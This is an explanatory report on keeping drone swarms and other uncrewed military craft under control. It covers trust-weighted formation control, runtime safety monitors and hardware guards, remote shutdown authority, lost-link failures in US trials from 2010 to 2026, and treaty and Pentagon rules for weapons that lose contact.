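The related paper also describes a way to correct the drone itself. If a worn motor leaves the drone flying at 4 metres per second while its trusted neighbours fly at 5, the drone raises its motor command by a quarter. This works only if the motor has spare power, and the motor faults in the simulations could not be corrected this way.

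### What Trust-R's raters saw

Pang and Liu simulated six quadcopters, one of which had a degraded motor that pushed it sideways and limited its speed to 40% or 70% of normal. They mention sensor failures as a reason for the method but did not simulate any. The swarm performed each of two tasks at both levels of damage, with and without Trust-R. Fifty people recruited online watched videos of the eight flights and rated their trust in the swarm from 1 (complete distrust) to 5 (complete trust).

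| | Moving between two inspection areas | Diverted to a car accident |
|---|---|---|
| Error in direction, old rule | 40° | 19° |
| Error in direction, Trust-R | 3° | 4° |
| Final distance from target, old rule | 20.6 m | 9.8 m |
| Final distance from target, Trust-R | 2.0 m | 3.2 m |
| Mean trust, old rule | 1.94 | 2.18 |
| Mean trust, Trust-R | 3.83 | 4.08 |

Median trust rose from 2 ("distrust") to 4 ("trust") in both tasks. Pang and Liu's table also labels the decimals as medians, but their text calls them means, which is more plausible for whole-number ratings. The ratings show that a formation flying straight looks trustworthy on video, but the smaller errors in direction and distance are better evidence that the method worked.

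Trust-R's main weakness is that people supply the trust levels. Only 11% of raters in the first task and 17% in the second identified the failed drone from its own movements, although the raters said that identifying it was fairly easy. Another 51% and 41%, respectively, noticed that something was wrong in the part of the swarm around it. An operator who marked the wrong drone as failed would reduce a working drone's influence and leave the failed drone with its full influence. The related paper, which used twelve scenarios, also reported that mean trust rose from 2.4 to 4, but the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21).

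Pang and Liu hoped that a learning algorithm would eventually replace the human raters, and later work has moved in that direction. SHIELD's drones calculate their trust in one another from sensor evidence and behaviour, and Rudzītis and Chiumento's filter evaluates each message separately. Before Trust-R, Saulnier and colleagues had already proposed a method that needs no rater, in which robots ignore neighbours whose data differ widely from their own. These methods protect the formation from the failed drone, but they don't stop that drone from hitting a building.

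### A backup that takes over

Runtime assurance addresses that danger. A simple safety function monitors the main controller, which may be a person or complex software, and takes over when the craft is about to break a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers can check the safety function without understanding everything the main controller might do, and need not repeat the check after each update to the main software.

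The monitor has to act before the limit, because a craft can be within its limits and already certain to break them. For a drone approaching a wall at speed *v*, with reaction time τ and braking deceleration *a*, the last safe distance is

*d* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*).

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 3.6 metres per second squared, a drone needs about 4 metres to stop from 5 metres per second and about 15 metres from 10. If the backup manoeuvre is more complicated than braking, the monitor can simulate it from the drone's present position. If the simulated path stays within every limit and ends in a state the drone can hold, the monitor lets the main controller continue.

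The US Air Force has used this principle on F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

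*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that it also saved an F-22 pilot in June 2020. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). These counts don't include a figure for needless activations, but real saves are much stronger evidence than any drone swarm simulation.

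Auto GCAS acts only after the point at which a pilot would normally have pulled up. This avoids interrupting low flying in combat and makes the decision to intervene easier, because a pilot who has not reacted by then is probably unconscious or disoriented. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override the system. A drone's main software should not be able to override its safety system, because hijacked software would do so.

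A full takeover interrupts the mission. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead blend the two commands:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. λ rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. Singletary and colleagues flew the system on a modified F-16 in 14 test scenarios over five flights. The pilot tried to exceed limits on acceleration, altitude and area, and the system kept the aircraft within them every time. In a swarm, blending could keep a drone in formation while steering it away from a boundary. It would also leave a hijacker with partial control up to that boundary.

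Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the craft. This is a particular problem for a faulty member, because a worn motor may make its stopping distance longer than the value the monitor uses. False position data could also cause the monitor to make errors.

### Circuits that software cannot overrule

If the monitor runs on the same computer as the main controller, an intruder may be able to switch off both. In *Guarded Swarms*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) therefore put the last check in simple analogue circuits between the flight controller and the motors. A typical circuit compares a sensor's voltage with a fixed limit, so it has no program to hack.

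The software layer above these circuits turns time-limited sensor reports into missions, which begin only after the reports agree and a person approves. The software then sends commands to the motors, and any one of these guards can intervene:

| Guard | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust limiter | A motor command that is too strong or rises too fast | Limits the thrust |
| Tilt and rotation guard | Too steep an angle or too fast a turn | Limits or cuts the thrust |
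| Proximity guard | A nearby obstacle | Freezes or adjusts the thrust |
| Power and heat guard | Too much current or heat | Shuts the system down |
| Radio guard | The loss of a continuous radio tone, or a "kill code" | Lands the vehicle or shuts it down |
| Emergency stop | A manual switch | Stops the vehicle |

Giving every guard a veto makes a missed danger unlikely, but it adds false alarms. If each of the six wrongly intervened on 1% of flights, independently of the others, about 6% of flights would have at least one needless intervention. The guards also check only the vehicle's physical state, so they would not stop a drone that flies smoothly, and at a safe distance from every obstacle, to the wrong target.

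Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi state that a guard can act within microseconds, but they left testing to later work. In a first simulation, with two drones and one ground vehicle, Borghoff and colleagues modelled the guards in software. They had a compromised program fly a drone at a building. When that program also had to apply the veto, it ignored the veto and the drone crashed in all ten runs. When a separate gate passed on only approved commands, the drone stopped about 6 metres from the building in all ten runs.

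The separate gate accounts for the entire difference between the two tests, since both used the same safety board and limits. The result doesn't show that the gate would survive an attack on the whole computer. The simulated gate ran on the same machine as everything else, so testing this requires real circuits.

An accident during development exposed two more gaps. The software kept reissuing an approved mission under new numbers, treated each copy as a new mission, and sent both drones after the same target. They collided because each had only a forward-looking proximity sensor and they approached each other from above, below and the side. The tilt guard then froze the commanded position, but this could not right an overturned drone. Borghoff and colleagues concluded that proximity sensors must cover every direction and that the veto must act directly on the motors.

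### Putting the coordination rules in hardware

The analogue guards protect one vehicle at a time. The programmable chip that Borghoff and colleagues proposed in July 2026 would enforce some of the rules for the group as well, which would give three layers:

1. Adaptive software interprets sensor data and suggests plans.
2. A programmable chip checks whether the vehicles may carry out a plan together.
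3. Circuits near the motors block physically dangerous commands.

The chip would receive a short record with the topic, sender, confidence value, time stamp, expiry time and priority. It would not examine images or interpret a plan. It could refuse to release a mission if the evidence was too old or a required approval was missing, but a false report with high confidence and a recent time stamp would still pass.

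Without a prototype or measurements, nobody can tell how fast or reliable the chip would be. The order in which the chip handles records could also affect the mission, for example if it repeatedly delayed records about one topic. Because people can reprogram such a chip, the update process would need strong protection.

When a guard stops one vehicle, the others currently continue their tasks. Borghoff and colleagues would like the group to reassess the mission, and perhaps abort it, but have not worked out how to do this safely. A false abort signal could stop every vehicle at once.

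### The dispute over remote shutdown

Remote shutdown carries the same risk. An enemy who gains control of the shutdown system can stop the whole force, and would probably do so at the worst moment. However, remote shutdown also lets a commander stop a rogue drone that breaks none of the physical limits, such as one flying smoothly towards friendly troops. Military policy may also call for a means of deactivation.

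The danger depends partly on whether the drone stops when it receives a signal or when it loses one:

| Enemy action | Drone stops on receiving a code | Drone stops on losing a tone |
|---|---|---|
| Jams the radio | A rogue drone flies on | Every jammed drone stops |
| Steals the code or copies the tone | The enemy can stop every drone that accepts the code | The enemy can keep a rogue drone flying |

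The radio guard in Guarded Swarms uses both signals, so either jamming or a stolen code could stop vehicles that are working properly. This design may suit a test range, where stopping is usually safe. Over a battlefield, a drone that shuts down may fall on someone, and one that lands may be captured with its equipment.

Borghoff and colleagues showed in simulation that a safety device can be used against its owner. They held the safety board's clock at zero, so the board could not determine whether its sensor readings were recent. It blocked every command and kept a healthy vehicle on the ground in all ten runs. In a separate test, they froze the clock at a plausible time and stopped the sensors, and the board kept accepting their last readings indefinitely. An independent timer on the board would prevent both failures.

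Some arithmetic helps to decide whether a shutdown system is worth having. Let *r* be the probability that a drone goes rogue during a mission, *K* the harm it would do, and *e* the chance that the system stops it in time. Let *q* be the probability that the enemy captures the system, *M* the number of drones this would stop, and *L* the cost of losing each one. The system is worthwhile if

*reK* > *qML*.

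Suppose *r* is 10%, *e* is 80% and a rogue drone does 50 times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. The expected benefit is then 4*L*. If one code stops all 100 drones in a force, the system is worthwhile only if the chance of the enemy capturing the code is below 4%. If each code stops only ten drones and the enemy can steal just one code, the limit rises to 40%. Keeping all ten codes on the same computer would remove this advantage, because the enemy could steal them together.

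The case for remote shutdown is therefore strongest for armed drones near friendly troops, where *K* is large. For an unarmed relay, remote shutdown may do more harm than good. A code that only disables the weapon is often a good compromise, since an enemy who stole it could stop an attack but could not bring down the drones or end their surveillance.

### Who should be able to stop a drone

Authority held by one commander is vulnerable to a stolen key and to a lost connection. Dividing it between several people can reduce both risks. Suppose the enemy has a 5% chance of compromising any one key holder, and each holder has a 20% chance of being out of contact when the order is needed:

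| Approvals needed | Chance that the enemy can misuse the system | Chance that commanders cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.8% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 10% |
| All three | 0.01% | 49% |

Requiring any two of three holders is better on both counts than relying on one. In a coalition, the three could be the drone's owner, the local commander and the coalition headquarters. The figures assume independent risks, but a jammer beside the drone would cut off all three holders at once, and holders who share a computer network could lose their keys together.

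Milder measures need less protection. A local commander acting alone could temporarily disable a drone's weapon, because he can reverse the decision if he is wrong. Permanently erasing its keys or destroying it should require a second approval. Partner drones should be able to request a shutdown but not order one, because in the voting experiments a few colluders and a couple of honest mistakes could expel a sound robot. The guards near the motors need no approval because they have to act in a fraction of a second.

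### How to confirm a shutdown order

A shutdown order could work like this:

1. The required holders sign an order that names the drone, the action, the time of issue, an expiry time and a serial number.

2. A small chip, separate from the drone's main software, checks the signatures and rejects an old or repeated order.

3. The chip sends a signed receipt and carries out the order through the gate to the motors.

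4. A partner drone, a radar or a person confirms that the drone has actually landed or disarmed.

The separate chip is necessary because a hijacked controller would ignore the order, just as the compromised program in the simulation ignored the veto. An analogue circuit can recognise a tone but cannot check a digital signature, so stronger protection against false orders requires putting some software back into the safety system. That software should be short enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

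The last step guards against a false receipt. If no receipt arrives, the drone may have missed the order, or obeyed it and lost its radio. Commanders should keep treating the drone as dangerous until someone has seen it stop.

The expiry time must be chosen carefully. Borghoff and colleagues tested delays in human approval for an interception. Approvals that arrived 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the threat was first confirmed released the mission in every run. Approvals that arrived after 20 seconds never did, because the evidence had expired at about 18 seconds. A short expiry time similarly prevents an old shutdown order from stopping a drone that has since been repaired. But a jammed drone may not receive the order before it expires, so the holders must be ready to reissue it.

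### Readmitting a repaired member

Some safety systems restore control within seconds. Auto GCAS returns it to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path, according to The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022). The system doesn't require proof that the pilot has recovered, because it can intervene again.

In the Guarded Swarms simulation, the proximity guard took over when a drone came within 10 metres of an obstacle and released it only when it was more than 12 metres away. The gap keeps the guard from repeatedly switching on and off when a drone is near the limit. A command system could similarly require more evidence to restore a member's role than to suspend it. In Borghoff and colleagues' design for turning sensor reports into missions, a vehicle that has lost contact keeps to safe local behaviour until it receives new mission instructions, even if the link is restored sooner.

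After a more serious failure, the evidence should match the cause:

| Cause | Evidence that somebody has fixed it |
|---|---|
| Worn motor | A mechanic has replaced it, and the drone matches a sound one in speed and power use |
| Forged satellite signals | The drone's position agrees with a landmark or a partner's measurement |
| Malicious software | The drone has clean software and new keys, an attestation confirms the software, and engineers have closed the original weakness |
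| Unknown | There is none yet, so the drone should get only harmless tasks |

Good behaviour alone is weak evidence. By the statistical method that Borghoff and colleagues use, after *n* tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84).

That is 28% after ten clean tests and 16% after twenty, and bringing it down to 1% would take about 380. A mechanic who finds and replaces the broken part provides better evidence much sooner. For a former insider, even 380 clean tests would prove little, because malicious software can stay inactive during testing.

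A repaired drone could regain influence gradually, but Trust-R's recommended settings would return most of it too early. In the swarm of six, raising the drone's trust level from 0 to 0.5 would increase its weight from 3.8% to 13%, while full trust would give it only 17%. A lower value of η at the middle level would make the return more gradual. The command system could also let the drone take pictures again well before letting it lead the formation or relay orders.

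## Lost links and failed trials of uncrewed craft

A shutdown order can reach a drone only while its radio works. Once the link fails, the drone has to follow its lost-link procedure, the instructions its crew loaded before departure. American trials with real craft in 2010, 2020 and 2025 show how these instructions, or the software around them, can fail with no enemy present. Most public information about the causes comes from brief official statements and from news reports that rely partly on anonymous sources.

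### What a craft does without its link

The craft typically restarts a timer whenever it receives a message from its controllers. If the timer runs out before the next message arrives, the craft begins its lost-link procedure. Crews often combine several actions, such as having a drone circle for ten minutes, then climb, then fly home.

| Action | When it works well | How it can go wrong in combat |
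|---|---|---|
| Wait, by circling or stopping | The loss is brief | A jammer can hold the craft in one place, where it is an easy target, until its fuel runs out |
| Climb | A hill is blocking the signal | Enemy radar can see the craft more easily, and it may get in the way of other aircraft |
| Return | The route home is safe | The enemy can follow it to its base, or its own side may take it for an attacker |
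| Land | Friendly forces hold the ground below | If they have lost that ground, the enemy gets the craft and perhaps its keys |
| Continue the mission | Planners expected radio silence | Nobody can call off an attack if civilians or friendly troops move into the area |
| End the flight, by crashing or self-destructing | The craft is heading for a crowded area | Jamming alone can destroy a sound craft, and the wreckage can hit people |

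In peacetime, waiting is usually enough to recover a lost link. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), uncrewed aircraft normally circle where they lost contact, and operators almost always regain control soon afterwards. Links are often lost for ordinary reasons. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, counted 19 aborts in a trial of a small Army drone. It thought three might be due to lost links, possibly because there was no longer a clear line of sight between the aircraft and the ground antenna. The drone had no fuel gauge, and four other aborts involved fuel. All four coincided with crashes.

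Fuel also limits how long an aircraft can wait:

longest wait = remaining flying time − time to fly home − reserve.

A drone 20 minutes from its base with 60 minutes of fuel, including a 10-minute reserve, can wait 30 minutes before heading back. If a headwind doubles the return time, it can wait only 10 minutes.

A lost-link procedure that works for one drone may be dangerous for a group, because a jammer can cut off every member at once. If 25 drones all turn for the same landing point at the same height, some may collide, so planners should give each its own height and arrival time. A larger group also gives the procedure more chances to fail. Suppose each of the 25 drones loses its link on one flight in ten, and the procedure fails in one loss out of a hundred. The group will have a runaway drone about once in 40 missions. If the enemy jams all 25, the chance of at least one runaway on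 that mission is 22%.

An enemy who knows the lost-link procedure can also exploit it. If jammed drones always fly home, he can end a reconnaissance mission by switching on a jammer. Crews can make this harder by varying the drone's response according to its location and task. A scout deep in enemy territory might finish its planned route in radio silence, while an armed drone might fly on with its weapon locked.

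### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 1.4 tonnes, took off on a routine test flight from Webster Field in southern Maryland. *Fire Scout to resume flying at Yuma* (Cavas, 2010) reports that the operators lost the control link about 75 minutes into the flight. The helicopter should have returned to its base automatically, but it flew about 23 miles in roughly the opposite direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and ordered the helicopter home, where it landed undamaged.

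Space War reports that this took 20 minutes, while IEEE Spectrum, citing the New York Times, reports about 30. According to the Navy, the helicopter never came within 40 miles of the capital. If it covered the 23 miles in 20 to 30 minutes, it would have needed another 35 to 52 minutes to reach the capital at the same speed.

Admiral James Winnefeld, whose command was responsible for defending Washington, later said his staff had to choose between letting the helicopter run out of fuel, in the hope that it would crash in a field, and shooting it down, possibly over a populated area. Fighters were about to take off when the operators regained control, although Winnefeld said the military was "not close" to shooting. The Register reports that a crewed fighter in Afghanistan shot down a Reaper drone to keep it from crossing a border after it, too, failed to follow its safety procedure.

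The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that allowed the aircraft to depart from its programmed procedures, and a rear admiral called it a flaw in the software's logic. The trigger is less certain. According to The Register, a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine and caused it to abandon the routine. The Navy statements quoted there do not confirm this, but it is plausible. For example, if the software started the return after ten seconds of silence and any message cancelled it, a last-moment command would cancel the return, and the aircraft would fly on unless the timer restarted. A safer rule would restart the timer after every message and cancel a return only after several seconds of steady contact.

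The operators noticed the lost link, and the helicopter's transponder sent air-traffic controllers the code for lost communications. The code was accurate, but it could mislead controllers by giving them reason to expect the aircraft to return home. The software could have run a simple check on whether the aircraft was getting closer to its base. An aircraft flying the wrong way at 60 miles per hour is two miles farther from its base after two minutes, which should be enough to restart the return or trigger a landing.

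The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts and wrote new software. It moved the first flights after the grounding to a sparsely populated range at Yuma, Arizona, and required engineers to validate the software before testing resumed in Maryland. It disclosed the incident 23 days later, and only after journalists asked. The programme's year-end summary in the US Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2010) did not mention the incident and reported "no significant software issues", although officials planned another software version to correct deficiencies found in flight tests.

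The Navy defended the aircraft by pointing out that Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since 2006 without a similar incident. This is weak evidence about the return procedure, which runs only when the link fails. The flight hours don't show whether the procedure failed in one of every hundred lost links, which would be a fairly good record, or one in five, which would be terrible. The link may well have failed often. In June 2011 the Pentagon's test office called the Fire Scout's data links fragile and found that more than half of its missions had failed, according to Defense One's *Fire Scouts in theater outshine test performances* (2011). Navy officials replied that the aircraft on deployment were performing well. The same test report also showed a danger of using self-destruction as a fallback, since an operator could start the helicopter's self-destruct sequence with a tap of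 the space bar (HeliHub, 2011).

### Golden Horde's missed targets

Golden Horde was a US Air Force programme to develop bombs that share information in flight and divide targets among themselves. An F-16 dropped the first two on 15 December 2020. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, or AFRL, the test went like this:

1. The bombs made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer.

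2. They applied rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, under which the jammer was not the most important target.

3. They worked out together which two targets had the highest priority.

4. The resulting guidance commands did not get through to the navigation systems.

5. The bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

The rules of engagement steered the bombs away from the jammer, as the planner intended. But they missed their chosen targets through a fault, because somebody had loaded the wrong flight software. Defense News' *US Air Force’s ‘Golden Horde’ swarming munitions program to get second chance* (2021) quotes Brigadier General Heather Pringle, who commanded the laboratory, as explaining that this software could not accept updates from the processor that ran the bombs' cooperation. It adds that the test met nine of its 13 objectives. The cause is official,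 and better established than that of the Fire Scout's failure.

The bombs had a working radio link and a sound plan, so neither had a reason to distrust the other. But each could agree to attack a target it could not steer towards. In a larger group, the other bombs would treat those targets as covered and move on. To prevent this, each bomb could report whether its navigation system had accepted the new target and whether its course had changed. If no confirmation arrived within a second or two, a partner could take over the target. Here there were only two bombs and both had the same fault, so neither could have taken over for the other.

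Attestation might not have caught the mistake, because the wrong version of a program can still be genuine and carry a valid signature. The list of approved software would have to specify which versions work together. A more direct test would be to send a harmless course change through the whole system while the bomb is still on the aircraft and check that the navigation system accepts it.

The fail-safe worked as intended, and the bombs came down at a place that planners had chosen. This was a reasonable fallback on a test range. In a war, friendly troops or civilians may have moved there since the planners chose it, and bombs that cannot accept a new target also cannot accept a warning that people are there.

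Inside Defense reported that the laboratory was changing its software processes before the next flight. Engineers checked the corrected software in simulation before that flight, which took place on 19 February 2021. The four bombs identified a target that appeared during the test, divided several targets among themselves and struck them in a coordinated sequence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Weapon Swarming Project Fares Better in Second Test*. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* reports that six bombs hit every planned target in the last flight. The Air Force then moved the programme into a simulated environment where it could test such weapons faster. It had never intended to use this type of bomb in combat.

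### Two drone-boat accidents in 2025

In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy trials of autonomous boats. In the first, a support boat was towing a drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical attention. In July, a few weeks after that accident, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water.

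Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and two of its sources verified them. The boats came from BlackSea and its rival Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat drifting as the other approaches at high speed.

The causes are much less certain. A single anonymous source told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that made them autonomous. The Navy and both builders declined to comment to Reuters. A Navy spokesperson had told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" caused the capsizing, but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction.

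*The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, a post on the blog Isegoria, quotes a longer account of what appears to be the same accident. According to that account, safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the boat's autonomous mode. L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, replied that the operator was not its employee. If this account is right, the command was genuine and came from an authorised person, so it would have passed a signature check.

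Public accounts of the collision don't explain why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one. It may have been relying on old information. If a boat travelling at 15 metres per second stalls and stops sending reports, a partner that estimates its position from its last reported speed will, after ten seconds, place it up to 150 metres ahead of its real position and may steer into it. To stop in time, a partner that is also moving at 15 metres per second, needs one second to react and can slow by 2 metres per second squared has to detect the stalled boat at least 71 metres away. A boat that stops when something goes wrong therefore needs a way to warn its partners, preferably a light or radio beacon that works without the main computer.

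The training unit involved in the capsizing paused its activities for a safety review and added safety procedures. According to the account on Isegoria, the boats got a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, and rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, according to two of Reuters' sources. The company said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause does not show that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

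### The same boats in 2026

The Navy and other American forces have since given these types of boat more dangerous work. *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that a Saronic boat had picked up the crew of a crashed helicopter. In July, during RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in the Pacific, a BlackSea boat carrying an explosive warhead rammed a decommissioned warship. It blew a substantial hole in the hull at the waterline while a second boat filmed the attack. Several days earlier, a Saronic boat that the Navy did not control had made the first American one-way attack of this kind in combat, at Bandar Abbas in Iran, according to *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026).

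These successes show that the boats can do useful work, but they are weak evidence of how often the boats fail. By the formula for judging a repaired drone from clean tests, one successful attack is consistent with a failure rate as high as 79%. Failures have also become more dangerous. In 2025 an accidental command capsized a support boat, and the same command could kill the support boat's crew if the drone boat were carrying a live warhead.

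Manufacturers tend to treat failures as a normal part of testing. Anduril, an American company that makes drones and the software to control them, told Reuters that failures in its own trials were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. That may be true, but Reuters could not establish how many flights of one Anduril drone had failed. A buyer needs to know the number of failures and the number of tests. To judge a fallback, the buyer also needs to know how many times the craft had to use it.

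### When a fault looks like a capture

No enemy interfered in any of these trials, but an enemy could have made each craft behave the same way. The craft's partners would have had to respond before anyone knew the cause.

| What partners could have seen | How an enemy could cause it | A first response that suits both |
|---|---|---|
| A silent helicopter flies away from its base | By hijacking it | Keep clear, warn air defences and try a second control station |
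| A bomb agrees to a target but does not turn towards it | By altering its software | Give the target to another bomb |
| A boat stops without warning | By jamming or disabling it | Mark its last known position as an obstacle and steer around it |
| A boat under tow starts its engine | By sending a command with a stolen key | Cut its power with a physical switch |

A group therefore needs the same tools for ordinary faults as for captured members: independent checks on behaviour, quarantine, a separate way to stop the craft, and proof of repair before it returns. It should usually start with the mildest. Suppose 98 out of every 100 silent drones are sound and the enemy has captured the other two. By the threshold rule for removing a suspect, immediately revoking a silent drone's credentials makes sense only if trusting a captured drone would do more than 49 times as much harm as losing a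 sound one. Ignoring the silent drone's target reports until a partner confirms them does far less harm than losing a sound drone, so the group can do that immediately.

Once a missing drone's fuel must have run out, revoking its credentials does almost no harm, even if the original problem was only a broken radio. A drone with 60 minutes of fuel that is still missing after 90 has crashed, landed somewhere or been captured. If it turns up intact, a technician can inspect it and issue new keys.

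Ordinary faults also give commanders data they rarely get from captured drones. A unit could record every lost link, how often the drone followed its lost-link procedure, and how often uncompromised drones strayed. After a few hundred flights, it would have a measured estimate of how often uncompromised drones look hijacked. Behavioural tests need this false-alarm rate, but their designers have mostly had to assume it.

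## What law and military policy require when control is lost

Engineers and crews chose the lost-link procedures in those American trials, but treaties dictate how soon some mines must stop working once nobody controls them. Newer policies on autonomous weapons require a way to switch a system off, but they set no such time limits or failure rates and give no definite rule on when one machine may exclude another.

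### Mines that have to disarm themselves

Sea mines that broke loose in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on killing Chinese sailors and fishermen after the fighting ended. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 was partly a response to these deaths. It forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also forbids laying anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose and using torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing. The convention formally applies only if every state in the war has joined it, although many lawyers regard its main rules as binding on all navies.

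An hour is a sensible limit for a drifting mine, which a two-knot current carries less than 4 km in that time. A drone flying at 20 metres per second, however, covers 72 km in an hour.

Land mines come under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty of 1980 with a separate protocol for each type of weapon. Its Amended Protocol II, of 1996, sets figures for anti-personnel mines that artillery fires or aircraft drop. Each mine needs a mechanism that blows it up and a back-up that leaves it unable to explode, for example because a battery it depends on has run down. Manufacturers must design the mines so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. For 10,000 mines, that means:

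| Days after landing | Limit |
|---|---|
| Before day 30 | None, so all 10,000 may be live |
| Day 30 | At most 1,000 have failed to self-destruct |
| Between day 30 and day 120 | No further limit, so all 1,000 may be live |
| Day 120 | At most 10 still work |

If the first mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disarm 990 of the remaining 1,000 mines, so it can fail on at most 1% of them. If the first mechanism fails on 2% of the mines, 200 are left and the back-up can fail on up to 5%. A single fault can also disable both mechanisms. If a manufacturing error does this in 0.5% of the mines, 50 will still work after 120 days, five times the limit. A battery that dies early may stop a mine from self-destructing, but it also leaves the mine unable to explode.

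Mined ground can remain dangerous even when the mines meet these limits. On day 120 it may still hold 1,000 mines, of which 10 work, and nobody can tell which. A farmer who disturbs 50 of them has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one live mine. Most states have gone further than these limits and banned anti-personnel mines altogether under the Ottawa Convention of 1997.

A manufacturer would also need about 3,800 tests without a failure to show that a mine meets the stricter limit, based on the formula for judging a repaired drone from clean tests. Few drone makers have tested a lost-link procedure that often.

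The Hague treaty's one-hour limit starts when control is lost, while the other treaty's 30-day and 120-day limits start when the mine lands. This difference matters for drones because an enemy with a jammer can disarm any drone set to disarm itself an hour after its last contact. If the drone instead disarms itself three hours after launch, with or without contact, jamming doesn't change when it disarms, but a hijacker may be able to use its weapon for most of those three hours. A designer could use both kinds of timer, with a short one that starts at loss of contact for armed drones near civilians and a fixed one that starts at launch for the rest.

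Neither treaty covers most drones, including those that search for targets from the air. A drone that lands beside a road and waits to explode when a vehicle passes would fit the protocol's definition of a mine fairly well, since the definition depends on what sets the munition off. But the figures apply only to anti-personnel mines, and for anti-vehicle mines the protocol requires self-destruction or something equivalent only "to the extent feasible".

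### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It binds the department but is not a law. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that this definition has barely changed since 2012.

The directive may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The duties below come from the version of January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*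 (2023):

- **Stop or ask.** A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.
- **Limit failures.** The weapon must be robust enough to minimise both the probability of a failure and its consequences.
- **Resist interference.** It needs protection against tampering and cyber attack, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or an intruder could cause. Testers must assume an enemy who adapts.
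- **Allow deactivation.** Operators need clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

A lost link does not by itself trigger the first duty. Suppose an operator sends a weapon to destroy a radar within 20 minutes and inside a given area, and the link fails after three minutes. The weapon may continue because it can still meet those limits. If it has not found the radar after 20 minutes, it must stop because it cannot get new instructions from the operator. The 2012 version of the directive had a stricter rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft. If communications failed, the weapon could not select targets that no authorised person had chosen. The policy section of the 2023 version does not include the sentence that set this rule.

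The duty also works only if the weapon can detect that it has exceeded a limit. If forged satellite signals lead it out of its permitted area while its calculated position stays inside, the area limit will not stop it. The time limit still protects people on the ground, provided the weapon does not get its time from the same signals.

The directive excludes several things, including mines, unarmed craft and cyber capabilities. In a group of one scout and two bombers, it clearly covers the bombers, but it may not cover an unarmed scout that chooses their targets or a software agent that defends their computers. The Pentagon could avoid this gap by treating the whole group as one weapon system. That would be the better reading, because a false report from the scout can cause an engagement that the directive is meant to prevent.

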